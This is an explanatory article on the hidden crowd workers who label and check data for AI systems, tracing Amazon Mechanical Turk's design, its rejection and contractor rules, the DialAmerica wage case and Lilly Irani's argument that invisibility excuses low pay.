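# Hidden crowd workers behind AI systems and their low pay

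## Crowd work and the ways it is hidden

Crowd work is paid online work that a platform offers to many people at once, usually at a set price per task. Much of it supports artificial intelligence. Workers label photographs, transcribe speech, rate chatbots' answers and check software's decisions, and developers use the results to train and test their systems. Users of those systems seldom see any trace of the workers. Critics argue that this invisibility lowers workers' pay and makes poor treatment easier to accept.

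### One photograph, from developer to worker and back

Suppose, as a hypothetical but typical case, that a company is building software that lets a car recognise pedestrians. The software learns from examples, so the company, known as the AI developer, needs many thousands of street photographs in which someone has drawn a box around each pedestrian. The developer may post this work on a crowd platform itself, which makes it the requester, the person or company that posts tasks on the platform and decides whether to pay for the results. Or it may pay a vendor, a company that supplies data work to AI developers, to find the people. A vendor without enough staff may also post the work on a platform. The vendor is then the requester, and the developer's name may not appear anywhere.

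The requester cuts the job into microtasks, small units of paid online work that here consist of one photograph, one instruction and a price of, say, five cents. The platform lists each microtask for workers who meet the requester's conditions, which often include a minimum approval rating, the share of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters accepted. Someone at home reads the instruction, decides whether a cyclist or a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian, draws boxes around the pedestrians and submits them.

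Several workers may label the same photograph, and the requester's software keeps the boxes on which most of them agree. If the requester accepts a worker's boxes, the platform passes on the five cents. If not, the worker gets nothing for the time and their approval rating falls. The accepted boxes go into a dataset, the developer trains its software on them, and some years later a driver buys a car that brakes for people. The driver has dealt with a carmaker and may know the developer's name, but doesn't see the vendor, the platform or the worker.

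### Crowd workers, data workers and ghost work

The person who drew the boxes is a crowd worker and also a data worker, a wider term for anyone paid to produce, label, rate or check data for AI. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes two routes by which such work reaches people: platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for microtasks, and specialised companies such as Sama. A data worker at an outsourcing company is typically an employee, with a manager, a shift and an hourly wage. A crowd worker usually has none of these and is legally a self-employed contractor, without a minimum wage or other employee rights. Crowd workers can also be more hidden, because they may be unknown to everyone else in the supply chain, whereas an outsourcing company's employees are seen every day by supervisors and colleagues, even if no user of the finished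 product knows that the office exists.

Both arrangements can replace staff whom the developer would otherwise have hired directly. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of people who tagged misogyny in tweets, cites earlier research by Berg on how some firms came to rely less on in-house employees by breaking tasks down and dispersing them.

In 2019, Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri gave the name "ghost work" to human work that is routed through software and that customers believe is automated. It only partly overlaps with data work. When a hospital openly pays radiologists to label scans for an AI system, they are doing data work but not ghost work, because everyone knows that people did the labeling. A moderator who removes a post that the user believes a filter caught is doing ghost work, whether or not the decision is used to train a model.

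Raval (2021), in *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World*, notes that "invisible work" has come to cover everything from digital piecework to driving for Uber and delivering food. *Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* (2024), a plan for a workshop on pooling workers' data, more usefully separates microtask platforms from those for freelancing, for rides and deliveries, and for care and household work. Customers can see their driver, so anything hidden about driving must be something other than the worker.

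### Invisible work before the platforms

Sociologists were writing about unseen work well before online crowd work existed. In *Invisible Work*, Arlene Kaplan Daniels (1987) began from the everyday notion that work is what people must do to get paid. Housework, volunteering and the effort of keeping social life going don't fit that notion, so they go unnoticed and are held in lower esteem. She argued that calling them work would dignify the labour and win respect for the people who do it. In her account, the work is invisible because it is unpaid. Critics of crowd work mostly argue instead that invisibility leads to low pay, and it is not obvious that her argument supports theirs.

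The phrase then spread, but *Mechanisms of invisibility*, a 2017 article by the sociologist Erin Hatton, found little agreement on what "invisible" meant. It proposed that cultural, legal and spatial mechanisms obscure work and so devalue it. Crowd work plausibly involves all three. Many people would regard drawing boxes as too trivial to be a job, the law commonly treats the worker as a small business, and the work happens in a private home, perhaps on another continent.

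*Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) gives the account that fits crowd work most closely. It argues that "No work is inherently either visible or invisible"; observers infer work from indicators such as straining muscles or a finished object, and the indicators change with the setting. The paper also distinguishes hidden workers from hidden work. Its example of a hidden worker is the domestic servant. The sociologist Judith Rollins, who took jobs as a maid for her research and interviewed other maids, found that employers supervised the cleaning minutely yet behaved as if the cleaner were absent. One employer turned the heating down when she went out for the day and left the maid in the house. With nurses, the work is hidden. Everyone on a ward can see the nurse, but hospitals routinely threw away nursing records once the patient had gone home.

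The worker and the work can also both be hidden. Star and Strauss describe two ways this happens. Consumers buy goods far from where people made them, or managers allocate money using numbers that represent work they have never watched. Both apply to the labelled photograph, because the driver buys the product far from the worker, and the requester knows the worker mainly by an approval rating.

Star and Strauss did not recommend visibility as such, because they concluded that invisibility can be good or bad, often depending on workers' discretion, autonomy and power over their own resources. In Iowa, more than 300 nurses and nursing researchers drew up a classification of everything nurses do, so that the work would count in medical records and research. Greater visibility can bring surveillance and more paperwork, and nurses who wanted recognition also wanted to keep their discretion. Recording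 that a nurse sat with a dying patient is very different from prescribing what the nurse should say. Some of the maids Rollins interviewed parked out of sight so that their employers would not learn they owned cars.

Crowd workers face the same trade-off online. A worker can use a log of every minute spent to prove underpayment, but a requester or platform with access to the log would also see every pause. *Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability, Combat Surveillance* outlines a workshop in which participants would consider the burdens, as well as the benefits, that collecting data about invisible labour might bring to workers.

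### Who cannot see whom

Bangham and colleagues (2022) ask in *Invisible Labour in Modern Science*, "What is invisible to whom, and when does this matter?" For crowd work, the question has several answers, and a remedy for one kind of hiding may do nothing about another.

Crowd work is most obviously hidden from the product's users. They may not know that people labelled the training data, or that a person is doing the job while they use the product. Williams and Miceli recount research by Cornet, Le Ludec and Casilli on supposedly AI-powered security cameras. Workers in Madagascar were watching the video feeds in day and night shifts and picking out the anomalies themselves. A shop owner who rents such a camera is mistaken about what the product is, which seems more serious than a driver not knowing that people labelled the photographs used to train their car.

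The buyer of the work may know little more about the workers than the user does. A requester receives answers attached to an account, and may not know how long they took or what conditions the worker was in. When a developer buys through a vendor, it may see only a finished dataset and an invoice. The developer's ignorance is partly a choice, since it can ask the vendor what the workers earn.

Investors care whether a product runs on software or on people because labour costs tend to grow with every new customer. Williams and Miceli report that pressure from venture capitalists usually drives companies to hire workers who impersonate AI systems. They also cite a London investment firm's study of 2,830 European start-ups, which found no evidence of AI in 40 per cent of them, as a sign of how common concealed human labour is. The figure is weak evidence for this, since a start-up without AI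 may run on conventional software and conceal nobody. Regulators also have difficulty overseeing this work, because a labour inspector can visit a factory but cannot easily inspect the conditions of thousands of self-employed people working from home in many countries.

Crowd workers are also largely invisible to one another. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), a paper on the people who annotate datasets, points out that anonymity and geographical distance are significant barriers to collective action. Crowd workers who suspect that the pay is poor can't ask a colleague at the next desk, as office workers can, so they and others had to set up forums independently of the platforms. This isolation could hold down pay even if everyone who used the products knew about the workers.

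Workers often cannot see the buyer or the purpose of their work, though this gets less attention than the hiding of the workers themselves. According to *Whose Ground Truth?*, annotators often know little about a task's goals and tend to guess what the requester would want when an instruction is ambiguous. Williams and Miceli describe tasks that ask people to record their voices, or to upload selfies and pictures of their homes, without telling them what kind of system the material will train. These workers cannot refuse on grounds of conscience or weigh the risk to their privacy. If the requester's past conduct is also hidden, they cannot tell a reliable payer from one who rejects good work.

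### Effective hourly pay

Payment by the task obscures what an hour of work brings in. Effective hourly pay corrects for this. It is a worker's earnings divided by all the time the work takes, including unpaid searching, waiting, training and rejected tasks:

effective hourly pay = earnings ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

A hypothetical worker earns $6 for 60 minutes of paid tasks, after spending 30 minutes looking for those tasks and reading instructions. The worker's pay is $6 an hour if only the paid minutes are counted, but $4 an hour if all 90 are. If a requester then rejects $1 of the work, pay over the same 90 minutes drops to about $3.33 an hour.

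Crowd workers spend a substantial part of their working time unpaid. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a paper on how to document annotated datasets, cites a report in which workers spent 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, which would reduce a nominal wage of $6 an hour to about $4.62. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Meluso, Casari and colleagues, 2024) cites a later measurement, made with a browser plug-in, in which workers on Mechanical Turk spent nearly a third of their time on invisible tasks. The later estimate is higher, since 18 unpaid minutes per paid hour is 23 per cent of all working time. A requester who times only the task will therefore overestimate the hourly wage, quite possibly in good faith.

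### The pay claim and the justification claim

The claim about pay is that hiding workers causes them to be paid less. Finding that hidden workers are poorly paid does not establish this. Their pay may be low because many people can do simple tasks, because they have few alternatives where they live, or because no legal minimum applies, and each of these could also lower the pay of workers in full view. Low pay may also cause work to be hidden, as in Kaplan Daniels's account.

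Meluso and colleagues count labour as invisible if it is either not fully visible or not appropriately compensated. That may suit a study of software volunteers, but it cannot be used to test whether invisible work tends to be underpaid, because it makes underpaid work invisible by definition. Their narrower definition of visibility works better for this purpose. Under it, information about the work is visible when someone has recorded it, shared it and made it accessible to others. This definition does not include pay, so a researcher can check whether visibility and pay are correlated.

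To test whether hiding workers lowers their pay, researchers would need to compare cases where the task, skill and country are the same and only what people can see differs. If pay rises after workers learn which requesters pay well, hiding the requester was keeping pay down. The same is true of hiding workers from customers if a developer raises rates after its customers discover them. The claim would be weaker if such disclosures did not change pay, if openly acknowledged workers earned just as little for the same tasks, or if well-hidden workers earned a great deal. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) sets out Marx's view that the wage contract conceals exploitation because it looks like a fair exchange. On that view, making workers visible would not change the bargain, which gives some reason to doubt that disclosure would raise pay. Williams and Miceli, who want data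 work made visible, also say that visibility is not enough.

The justification claim is that hiding workers makes it easier to defend treating them worse than other workers. It is about what people find acceptable, so it could be true even if hiding had no effect on pay. A well-paid worker could still lack sick leave or any right of appeal, and hiding might help others see that as normal. It would support the claim if people tolerated unequal treatment while the workers were hidden but objected once they learned who did the work and on what terms. Defences that depend on the hiding, such as the argument that a task is merely a computing service or a pastime, would also support it.

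Some people defend the low pay for data work even though they know about the workers, which counts against the idea that the pay is accepted only because the work is hidden. Williams and Miceli report that those who commission it often regard about $2 an hour as fair in Kenya, Syria or Venezuela, and argue that paying more would disrupt local economies. Williams and Miceli reject this argument, and may well be right, but the people who make it know that the workers exist, where they live and roughly what they earn.

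## How Mechanical Turk hid its workers (2005 to 2012)

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk to the public in November 2005 and ran it until September 2026. Its early design is unusually well documented, partly because Amazon staff explained to programmers how and why the service hid its workers.

### From duplicate pages to "human-as-a-service"

Mechanical Turk began as a way to find duplicate product pages in Amazon's catalogue. Many vendors added products to the catalogue, and two vendors selling the same item could create separate pages for it, so a customer's search might return it several times. Amazon's engineers tried to find the duplicates with software and called the problem "insurmountable", according to *The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015). People could find them, but hiring and managing a large temporary workforce would have been slow and expensive, so the engineers built a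 website that handed out the comparisons one at a time. According to *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016), Amazon's own employees did the first of this work in spare moments, and only later did the company add a way to pay people and let outsiders in.

Amazon had other jobs like this, and Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, both Amazon employees, listed some of them in a 2006 article in the magazine ACM Queue. People had to decide whether scanned Japanese text ran vertically or horizontally, and pick the best street photograph of each shop in a business directory. Each answer was worth little, there might be millions to collect, and the volume changed so much from day to day that Amazon could not adjust its staffing to match. None of this required hiding the workers, but somebody had to bear the cost of slack days. Mechanical Turk left that cost with the workers,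 who were not paid for time spent waiting as permanent staff would have been.

Hiding the workers was part of how Amazon sold Mechanical Turk. The name comes from a chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769, which a human chess master operated from inside the cabinet. Barr and Cabrera wrote that the platform, like its namesake, presents "a mechanical front to conceal, or abstract" the people within. They used "abstract" in the programming sense. Programmers routinely use functions that other people have written, through a fixed set of commands called an application programming interface (API), without knowing how those functions work. Amazon's API let requesters' software send out a question and get back an answer, much as if another computer had supplied it.

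Amazon's slogan for Mechanical Turk was "artificial artificial intelligence". MIT Technology Review's *Pennies for Web Jobs* (2006) reported that Cabrera used it at a developers' conference in March 2006, where he described computers asking humans to do tasks instead of the reverse. That September Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, presented Mechanical Turk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology alongside the company's rented data storage and processing. He called Mechanical Turk "human-as-a-service", by analogy with software rented over the internet.

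Requesters knew that people did the work, and Amazon joked about it openly in its slogan. But requesters did not see who the workers were or how they worked. The work became ghost work, in Gray and Suri's sense, only when a requester put the workers' answers into a product and let its users assume that software had produced them.

### One task, step by step

Barr and Cabrera give the example task "Is there a dog in this picture?" A requester might want this answered for ten thousand pictures. Small requesters could post them through a web form, while large ones usually wrote a program to do it. The requester set a price of at least one cent per answer, chose how many workers should look at each picture, and deposited enough to cover their pay and Amazon's fee, which was 10 per cent in 2006.

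The requester then decided who could do the work. It could require a minimum approval rating or a passing score on a test, or restrict the task to certain countries. Workers who qualified found the task in a long list, read a short description, looked at a sample and decided whether to accept. Accepting the task started a timer. A worker who found that the task was broken, or took too long for the money, could return it without harming their rating, but earned nothing for the time already spent.

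After workers submitted their answers, the requester's software usually checked them. It might include some pictures whose correct answers the requester already knew and treat anyone who got those wrong as unreliable, or it might compare different workers' answers. Barr and Cabrera suggested giving each picture to five people and accepting any answer that three of them gave. The requester then approved or rejected the work. If the requester did nothing, the platform approved the work automatically after 30 days, or sooner if the requester had set a shorter period.

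Majority voting is cheap and fairly accurate for the requester, but less reliable for deciding whom to pay. Silberman and Irani describe a version in which two workers answer first, and both get paid if they agree. If they disagree, a third worker breaks the tie and whoever is in the minority gets nothing. If every worker answered yes-or-no questions correctly nine times in ten, independently of the others, each of the first two workers would be wrong and outvoted in 8.1 per cent of cases, and right but outvoted in 0.9 per cent. The requester would therefore reject 9 per cent of each one's answers, and a tenth of the rejected answers would be correct. The worker's approval rating on such tasks would settle at about 91 per cent, too low for any requester who required 95.

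Real tasks could be harder on careful workers, because errors are not independent when a picture is ambiguous. Barr and Cabrera wrote that the lack of a majority often signals an ambiguous question. But five yes-or-no answers always produce a majority. If a picture showed something that might be a wolf, the workers could split three to two, and the two in the minority could look careless.

### What each side could see

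Irani describes how differently the platform appeared to requesters and to workers. *Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analyses workers' comments on the platform's contract and describes what was missing from the worker's side.

| | Requester | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| The other party | An ID made of letters and numbers | A display name chosen by the requester |
| The other party's record | Approval rating, country and test results, available as filters | Nothing from Amazon about past payments or rejections |
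| The work | The finished output | A short description, the price and a sample |
| Time | Time elapsed between acceptance and submission | The time allowed, but not how long the task usually took |
| After a rejection | The output, which the requester could still use | Whatever explanation the requester had typed |

A display name could hide which company a task was for. Silberman and Irani report that LinkedIn had business cards transcribed through an intermediary that used the name "Oscar Smith", and that a Google speech recognition project appeared as "Project Endor". Workers could not look up the reputation of a company that used an invented name.

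Requesters could also escape a bad record more easily than workers could. McInnis and colleagues note that the contract allowed each worker only one account but did not limit requesters. A requester whom workers had learned to avoid could therefore start again under a new name, but a worker whose rating had fallen could not.

Barr and Cabrera wrote in 2006 that Amazon's system kept statistics on requesters similar to those it kept on workers, but that Amazon did not make them available to outsiders. Amazon could have published each requester's rejection rate without doing new research or revealing any worker's identity. Workers instead shared information about requesters on forums and, from early 2009, on Turkopticon, a site that Irani and Silberman built for reviewing requesters.

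### How the rules moved costs to workers

Amazon Web Services' developer guide, *Introduction to Amazon Mechanical Turk*, tells requesters that they pay "for satisfactory work (only)". If requesters had to pay for everything, some people would click at random and collect the money. Silberman and Irani, severe critics of the platform, accept that the power to reject work seems to have deterred this relatively well.

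But requesters could also reject work that wasn't careless. They had to give a reason, but the form accepted any text, so some typed "X" or a full stop. Workers also lost pay because of requesters' mistakes. One told McInnis and colleagues that a requester had rejected their work for skipping the translation part of a survey that had no translation part. In an ordinary job, an employer who gives faulty instructions still pays for the hours people spend following them.

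The contract also gave requesters full intellectual property rights over everything workers submitted, whether or not they paid for it, as Irani and Silberman (2013) explain in *Turkopticon*. A dishonest requester could therefore reject good answers and use them without paying. Silberman and Irani argue that this effectively legalised wage theft, since nobody could tell a dishonest rejection from an ordinary one. Amazon could have deterred careless work without this rule by letting requesters refuse payment but barring them from using the rejected answers, though it would have struggled to detect violations.

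Barr and Cabrera presented the advance deposit as protection against requesters who might not pay for completed work. The deposit ensured that requesters had the money to pay, but they could still withhold it by rejecting the work.

A rejection could harm a worker far more than the lost pay did, because it also lowered their approval rating. If a new worker with 100 approved tasks and no rejections did a batch of 20 tasks at five cents each, and the requester rejected them all because of faulty checking software, the worker would lose a dollar and their rating would drop from 100 to 83 per cent. Getting back to 95 per cent would take 280 further approvals in a row, all from tasks that accepted a lower rating.

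Workers could write to a requester to dispute a rejection, but the requester did not have to answer. Dahn Tamir, who ran large batches of tasks, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the worker's pay and that the process "has to function on autopilot". If a requester's time is worth $30 an hour, a two-minute reply costs a dollar, the price of 20 five-cent tasks. The founder of a crowdsourcing firm told Irani and Silberman that his team treated complaints as a sign that its checking method might need revision, but rarely reversed decisions it had already made, so workers who complained usually stayed unpaid.

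Answering workers was sometimes worth the requester's money, however. When McInnis and colleagues introduced an error into one of their tasks, 36 workers emailed them within minutes. The researchers withdrew the task and replied to everyone. Their ratings on Turkopticon had plummeted, but ended the day higher than before. They thought the effort had probably been worth it.

How often requesters rejected good work is much harder to establish. Two studies give better evidence of how rejection harmed workers than of how many it harmed. Irani and Silberman asked workers to propose a "Bill of Rights", and 35 of the 67 who responded felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. But the sample was small and the question was deliberately provocative. McInnis and colleagues had 1,092 comments from 391 American workers on the contract as it stood in November 2012, and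 437 of the comments dealt with rejection. However, the researchers had set the topics, and about 300 of the 437 came from discussions of two clauses about rejected work.

### The contractor terms and the DialAmerica case

To use the site, workers had to agree that they were independent contractors, not employees. Amazon described itself as a venue and disclaimed any part in disputes between workers and requesters. It later softened some of the wording, and in the platform's last months, Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* required requesters to have "good cause" for a rejection. But Amazon still took no responsibility for resolving disputes, so workers had nobody on the platform to ask whether a rejection met that standard.

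Under American wage law, signing such an agreement does not make someone a contractor. Courts look at how the parties actually deal with each other, and they had considered very similar work two decades before Mechanical Turk opened. In *Donovan v. DialAmerica Marketing, Inc.* (1985), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled on people who looked up telephone numbers at home for DialAmerica, a New Jersey company that sold magazine renewals by telephone. From 1976, the company gave home workers boxes of 500 cards with subscribers' names and addresses. The workers searched telephone books or called the operator, wrote down the numbers and returned the cards about a week later. DialAmerica paid them five cents for each completed card, and later seven and then ten, while researchers in its office earned the hourly minimum wage.

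The home workers had signed a document headed "Independent Contractor's Agreement". The Secretary of Labor sued anyway, alleging that the company paid them less than the minimum wage, and lost in the lower court. The appeals court reversed that part of the decision. It applied a six-factor test: the company's control over how the work was done, the worker's chance of profit or loss through managerial skill, the worker's investment, the skill required, the permanence of the relationship, and whether the work was integral to the business. It also considered whether the workers depended economically on the company.

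The lower court had relied heavily on the home workers' freedom to choose their hours and their lack of direct supervision. The appeals judges replied that these conditions are inherent in work done at home and prove little. They also rejected the argument that the workers were not dependent because most were earning only "pocket money". They pointed out that, on that reasoning, two people could do identical work for the same firm and one would lose the minimum wage because of a spouse's income. The judges ruled that the home workers were employees and sent the case back for the lower court to determine whether DialAmerica owed them back pay.

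Much of this applies to Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers also choose their hours, work at home, invest little and do simple tasks at a price set by someone else. The comparison is weaker on permanence and dependence. DialAmerica's home workers dealt with one company, often for long periods, and hardly any did similar work elsewhere at the same time. Felstiner observes that crowd platforms tend to produce short relationships between many workers and many firms, which employment law was not designed for. A requester who bought four minutes of someone's time did not look much like an employer, and Amazon denied being a party to the transaction.

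The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks. Silberman and Irani cite a 2015 study in which 10 per cent of requesters posted 98 per cent of the tasks, so some workers may well have depended on one large requester for much of their income. In 2012 Christopher Otey, a worker in Oregon, sued CrowdFlower, a requester that posted other firms' tasks on Mechanical Turk, arguing that its control over the work made him an employee. According to The Nation's *Is Crowdsourcing Bad for Workers?*, CrowdFlower maintained that the wage law did not cover people who choose which tasks to accept. The parties settled in July 2015, which left the legal question open.

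DialAmerica also complicates the claim that hiding workers lowers their pay. The company knew its home workers by name and saw them when they collected their cards. It still paid them by the card, while it paid office staff by the hour for the same work, so a contractor agreement can put people on worse terms even when the company knows who they are. Visibility may have mattered more for enforcement. The government could identify the workers, bring ten witnesses to a hearing and point to office staff doing the same job. Each of these would have been harder with workers known only by ID and scattered across many countries.

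### Amazon's case for anonymity

In June 2009, Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice president in charge of Mechanical Turk, defended showing requesters so little about workers. She told Irani that it made hiring efficient, because requesters had fewer decisions to make, and that it prevented discrimination against workers by race or gender.

Both points have some force. A requester who needs thousands of people within hours cannot read thousands of applications, and it is hard to turn workers down for being black or female without seeing their names or faces. Anonymity can also protect workers from retaliation. Irani and Silberman themselves partly obscured workers' email addresses on Turkopticon, because they expected workers to fear being punished for critical reviews.

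The design didn't fully protect workers from discrimination, though. Amazon let requesters exclude whole countries, and at one meetup Irani heard young engineers joke that they would block anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket, to catch Indian workers who had misreported their location. The anonymity was not secure either. Lease (2013) announced in *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous* that he and his collaborators had found a way to obtain some workers' personal information. The weak point was the worker ID, which was linked to the person's other Amazon accounts, according to Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance* for researchers. Workers also had to give up their anonymity to contest a rejection, because the contact form sent their name and email address to the requester, according to a later version of Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*.

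Even if Chiarella's defence justifies limiting what requesters could see of workers, it does not justify withholding requesters' payment records from workers or letting requesters reject work without a proper explanation. Amazon could have kept every worker anonymous and still published how often each requester refused to pay.

People in the industry gave Irani a commercial explanation for that gap. One manager called it a "prioritization problem". An employee of a crowdsourcing company, who was close to Amazon's engineers, said that Amazon had little reason to fix it, because workers were plentiful in a recession and requesters had to be persuaded to try the service. This account is second-hand, but it fits Amazon's position, since the company earned a fee on each payment and was short of buyers, not workers. The surplus of workers also makes it hard to use Mechanical Turk as evidence that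 hiding workers lowers their pay. It would have pushed pay down even on a fully transparent platform, and it also gave Amazon little incentive to make the platform transparent.

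## The argument that hiding workers excuses unequal treatment (2008 to 2016)

A surplus of workers made low pay possible, but it does not explain how people who liked to think of their industry as creative and egalitarian felt comfortable offering it. Lilly Irani, who had been a designer at Google before studying Mechanical Turk, thought that hiding the workers helped. In her papers, some written with Six Silberman, she made a detailed early case that hiding workers makes it easier to defend treating them worse than other workers.

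### Irani's argument in steps

Irani spread the argument over several papers and did not number its steps. As a list of premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Requesters get work done through code, web forms and spreadsheets, in which workers appear only as ID numbers. (Observation)
2. Dealing with workers in this way lets requesters see themselves as technologists and not as employers. (Interpretation)
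3. People in the industry describe the tasks as menial and the requesters' own work as innovative. (Observation)
4. Investors value a technology company more highly than a labour company. (Observation)
5. Companies that depend on crowd workers therefore have a financial reason to keep them out of sight. (Interpretation)
6. When someone questions the pay, people in the industry reply that the workers are free to leave, do it for fun, or live where the money goes far. (Observation)
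7. They find these replies believable because they cannot see how the workers live. (Interpretation)

Irani concludes that hiding workers makes it easier to defend giving them worse terms than others in the industry get. The premises about investors explain why a company would want to hide its workers, but the conclusion would hold even if investors did not care.

Irani based her observations on four years around the industry, including three crowdsourcing conferences and open-ended interviews with four requesters. Her observations show that people talked this way, but not how many did or whether they would have talked differently if they had known the workers.

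Irani's best example of how hiding workers might ease a manager's guilt comes from Stig Hammond, an IT blogger who welcomed Mechanical Turk in 2005. When a program that answered email broke down in his office, he gave its work to Wamique, a fast-rising support employee, who read each message and put the file in the right directory. Hammond felt bad about giving such mindless work to a colleague he respected. On Irani's reading, Mechanical Turk removed this problem by sending such work to strangers, so that people in the office could still feel like equals. The story supports her only in part. Hammond felt guilty because the work was boring, not because of the pay, and the office nicknamed Wamique the "Human API" even though they knew him.

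In *Difference and Dependence among Digital Workers* (2015), Irani goes further and argues that programmers' and entrepreneurs' sense of who they are depends on employing these workers and keeping them at a distance. A simpler explanation is that requesters think of themselves as technologists because they spend their days writing software, and they might do so even if the workers sat in the next room. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show some requesters the workers' names and circumstances, show others only ID numbers, and compare what each group paid and thought fair. Irani's research was ethnographic and did not include such a test.

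There is stronger evidence that people in the industry looked down on the tasks. Jeff Howe, who wrote *Crowdsourcing*, called them "dull, brainless, low-paid tasks" and illustrated this with a picture of a typing primate. Yet he used Mechanical Turk to transcribe his research interviews at a tenth of what professionals would have charged, and it is hard to see why professionals could charge that much if the work were brainless.

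The workers were not especially unskilled either. *Stories We Tell About Labor* (Irani and Silberman, 2016) cites a worker's tabulation of survey data in which nearly 58 per cent of the most active workers had at least a bachelor's degree. This undermines the idea that the pay was low because the workers could do nothing harder. It does not establish what the tasks were worth, since requesters pay for the task and a graduate can do a simple one.

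People can also look down on work without hiding the workers. One of Irani's examples is the early twentieth-century "computer", a skilled person, almost always a woman, who did calculations for scientists and engineers. The men who gave these women orders knew about them, but historians of the modern computer largely left them out.

### What investors pay for

Irani's evidence about investors comes mainly from an industry panel, where the chief executive of a crowdsourcing start-up discussed whether he ran a labour business or a software-as-a-service (SaaS) business, which rents out software online. A venture capitalist answered that "SaaS has a higher multiplier in the market" and that he had hoped the start-up was a technology company when he invested.

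A multiplier is a rule-of-thumb number that investors use to estimate what a company is worth, by multiplying a figure such as its annual revenue. A company with revenue of $10 million would be worth $20 million with a multiplier of 2 and $80 million with a multiplier of 8. Labour costs that rise with every new customer keep the multiplier down, unless the company can persuade investors that its workers are cheap, plentiful and unlikely to cause trouble.

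*Difference Work*, an interview with Irani and Sengul-Jones, describes a second incident. Irani was on a panel with another crowdsourcing chief executive when she saw him write "NO CONTROVERSY" in his notebook. She took this to mean that a dispute about workers could spoil his pitch to investors. Her reading is plausible, but it is a guess about a private note. The exchange about the multiplier is better evidence, although the investor in it was not deceived. He knew the company relied on workers and hoped the market would count it as software anyway.

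In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate was a shopping app that offered to use AI to complete customers' purchases at online shops. Prosecutors allege that Saniger raised more than $40 million from venture capital firms by making false statements about the app's AI (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). According to Morris (2025), people in the Philippines and Romania were handling the orders. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was "effectively zero". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, filed a parallel civil case (Digital Moneybox, *Feds, SEC charge app maker with fraud*). These reports were published before any trial, when the allegations were unproven.

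If the allegations are true, they support Irani's point about investors, because the lie was only worth telling if investors would pay more for automation than for people. One prosecution cannot show how common such lies are, and this one does not show that hiding the workers lowered their pay or made anyone feel better about it. Nate's hidden staff were call-centre agents rather than crowd workers, according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*, so a company can evidently hide people without a crowd platform.

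Irani had once helped to hide workers herself. Software could not decide every case, so Google hired workers in India to check whether advertisements linked to pornography or alcohol sales. Irani had to design the screen that told waiting advertisers that Google was checking their links, without revealing that people were doing it. These workers, too, appear to have been hired staff and not crowd workers. Irani thinks that the impression of clever algorithms was good for Google's share price, but her story shows only that the company hid the workers from its customers, not whether investors knew about them or would have cared.

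### Four defences of low pay

Irani records three common defences of paying crowd workers less than the American minimum wage: nobody forces them to do it, they do it for fun and pocket money, and the money goes far in the countries where they live. According to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), Amazon and its supporters also argue that Mechanical Turk was never meant to provide a full-time job. Krystal Kauffman relied on the platform for full-time work and later organised other workers. If hiding workers is what makes low pay defensible, these defences should stop persuading anyone who knows exactly who the workers are and how they live.

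Such knowledge most weakens the defence that the workers are only earning pocket money. Irani and Silberman found that for each worker who needed the money for rent or groceries, another was working for fun or to kill time. A requester who sees only an ID cannot tell which kind of worker is doing the task, so the defence is at best true of an unknown share of workers. Even if it were true of all of them, it would not justify much. The judges in the DialAmerica case had already rejected the argument that home workers who earned only pocket money could not be employees.

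The claim that the money buys more abroad also depends partly on ignorance. In surveys that Irani and Silberman cite, 46.8 per cent of workers lived in the United States, where this defence does not apply. A requester who opened a task to everyone offered Americans the same price as Indians, and could not justify the Americans' pay by the cost of living in India. Outside the United States and India, Amazon paid workers in gift certificates for its own website. Low local prices were not much help to these workers, because they could not use the certificates for rent or at the local market.

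A narrower version of the argument still holds when all these facts are known. Irani and Silberman accept that a worker in India might find $2 an hour generous where an American would balk at it. A requester who knew what an Indian worker's other options paid could reasonably consider $2 an hour a decent offer. But this doesn't settle who should benefit when the same work costs less in another country, and a requester who keeps the entire saving needs a further argument for doing so.

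"Nobody is forced" can mean that nobody makes the workers do the work, or that the workers have chosen the platform over their other options. The industry was guessing about the first. A crowdsourcing chief executive said that it was "really hard to coerce people to do something through a computer screen", but as Irani points out, he could not see where the work was done or who else was in the room. The second is probably true of nearly all the workers. Knowing their circumstances doesn't make it false, but it does make it look less like a defence.

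Kauffman started on Mechanical Turk in 2015, after an illness left her needing to work from home at a time when few employers allowed it. To the suggestion that workers chose low pay, she replies, "I had no meaningful choice." Sherry Stanley, who became Turkopticon's first lead organiser from among the workers, gives a similar account in Irani's 2025 history of the project. She lived in rural West Virginia as coal mining declined, with bills to pay and a computer but no transport.

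A defender who knew both women's stories could still say that they would have been worse off without the platform, since other employers offered them nothing. Kauffman would have trouble denying this, since her article protests at the income workers would lose when Amazon closed Mechanical Turk. But the best offer available can still be unfair, as when the only shop in a flooded town triples the price of water. The defender has to explain why a requester may take advantage of someone's lack of alternatives, and more information about the workers won't provide that explanation. Choosing to work for five cents is also different from choosing to have good work rejected, although the contract that workers accepted did give requesters that power.

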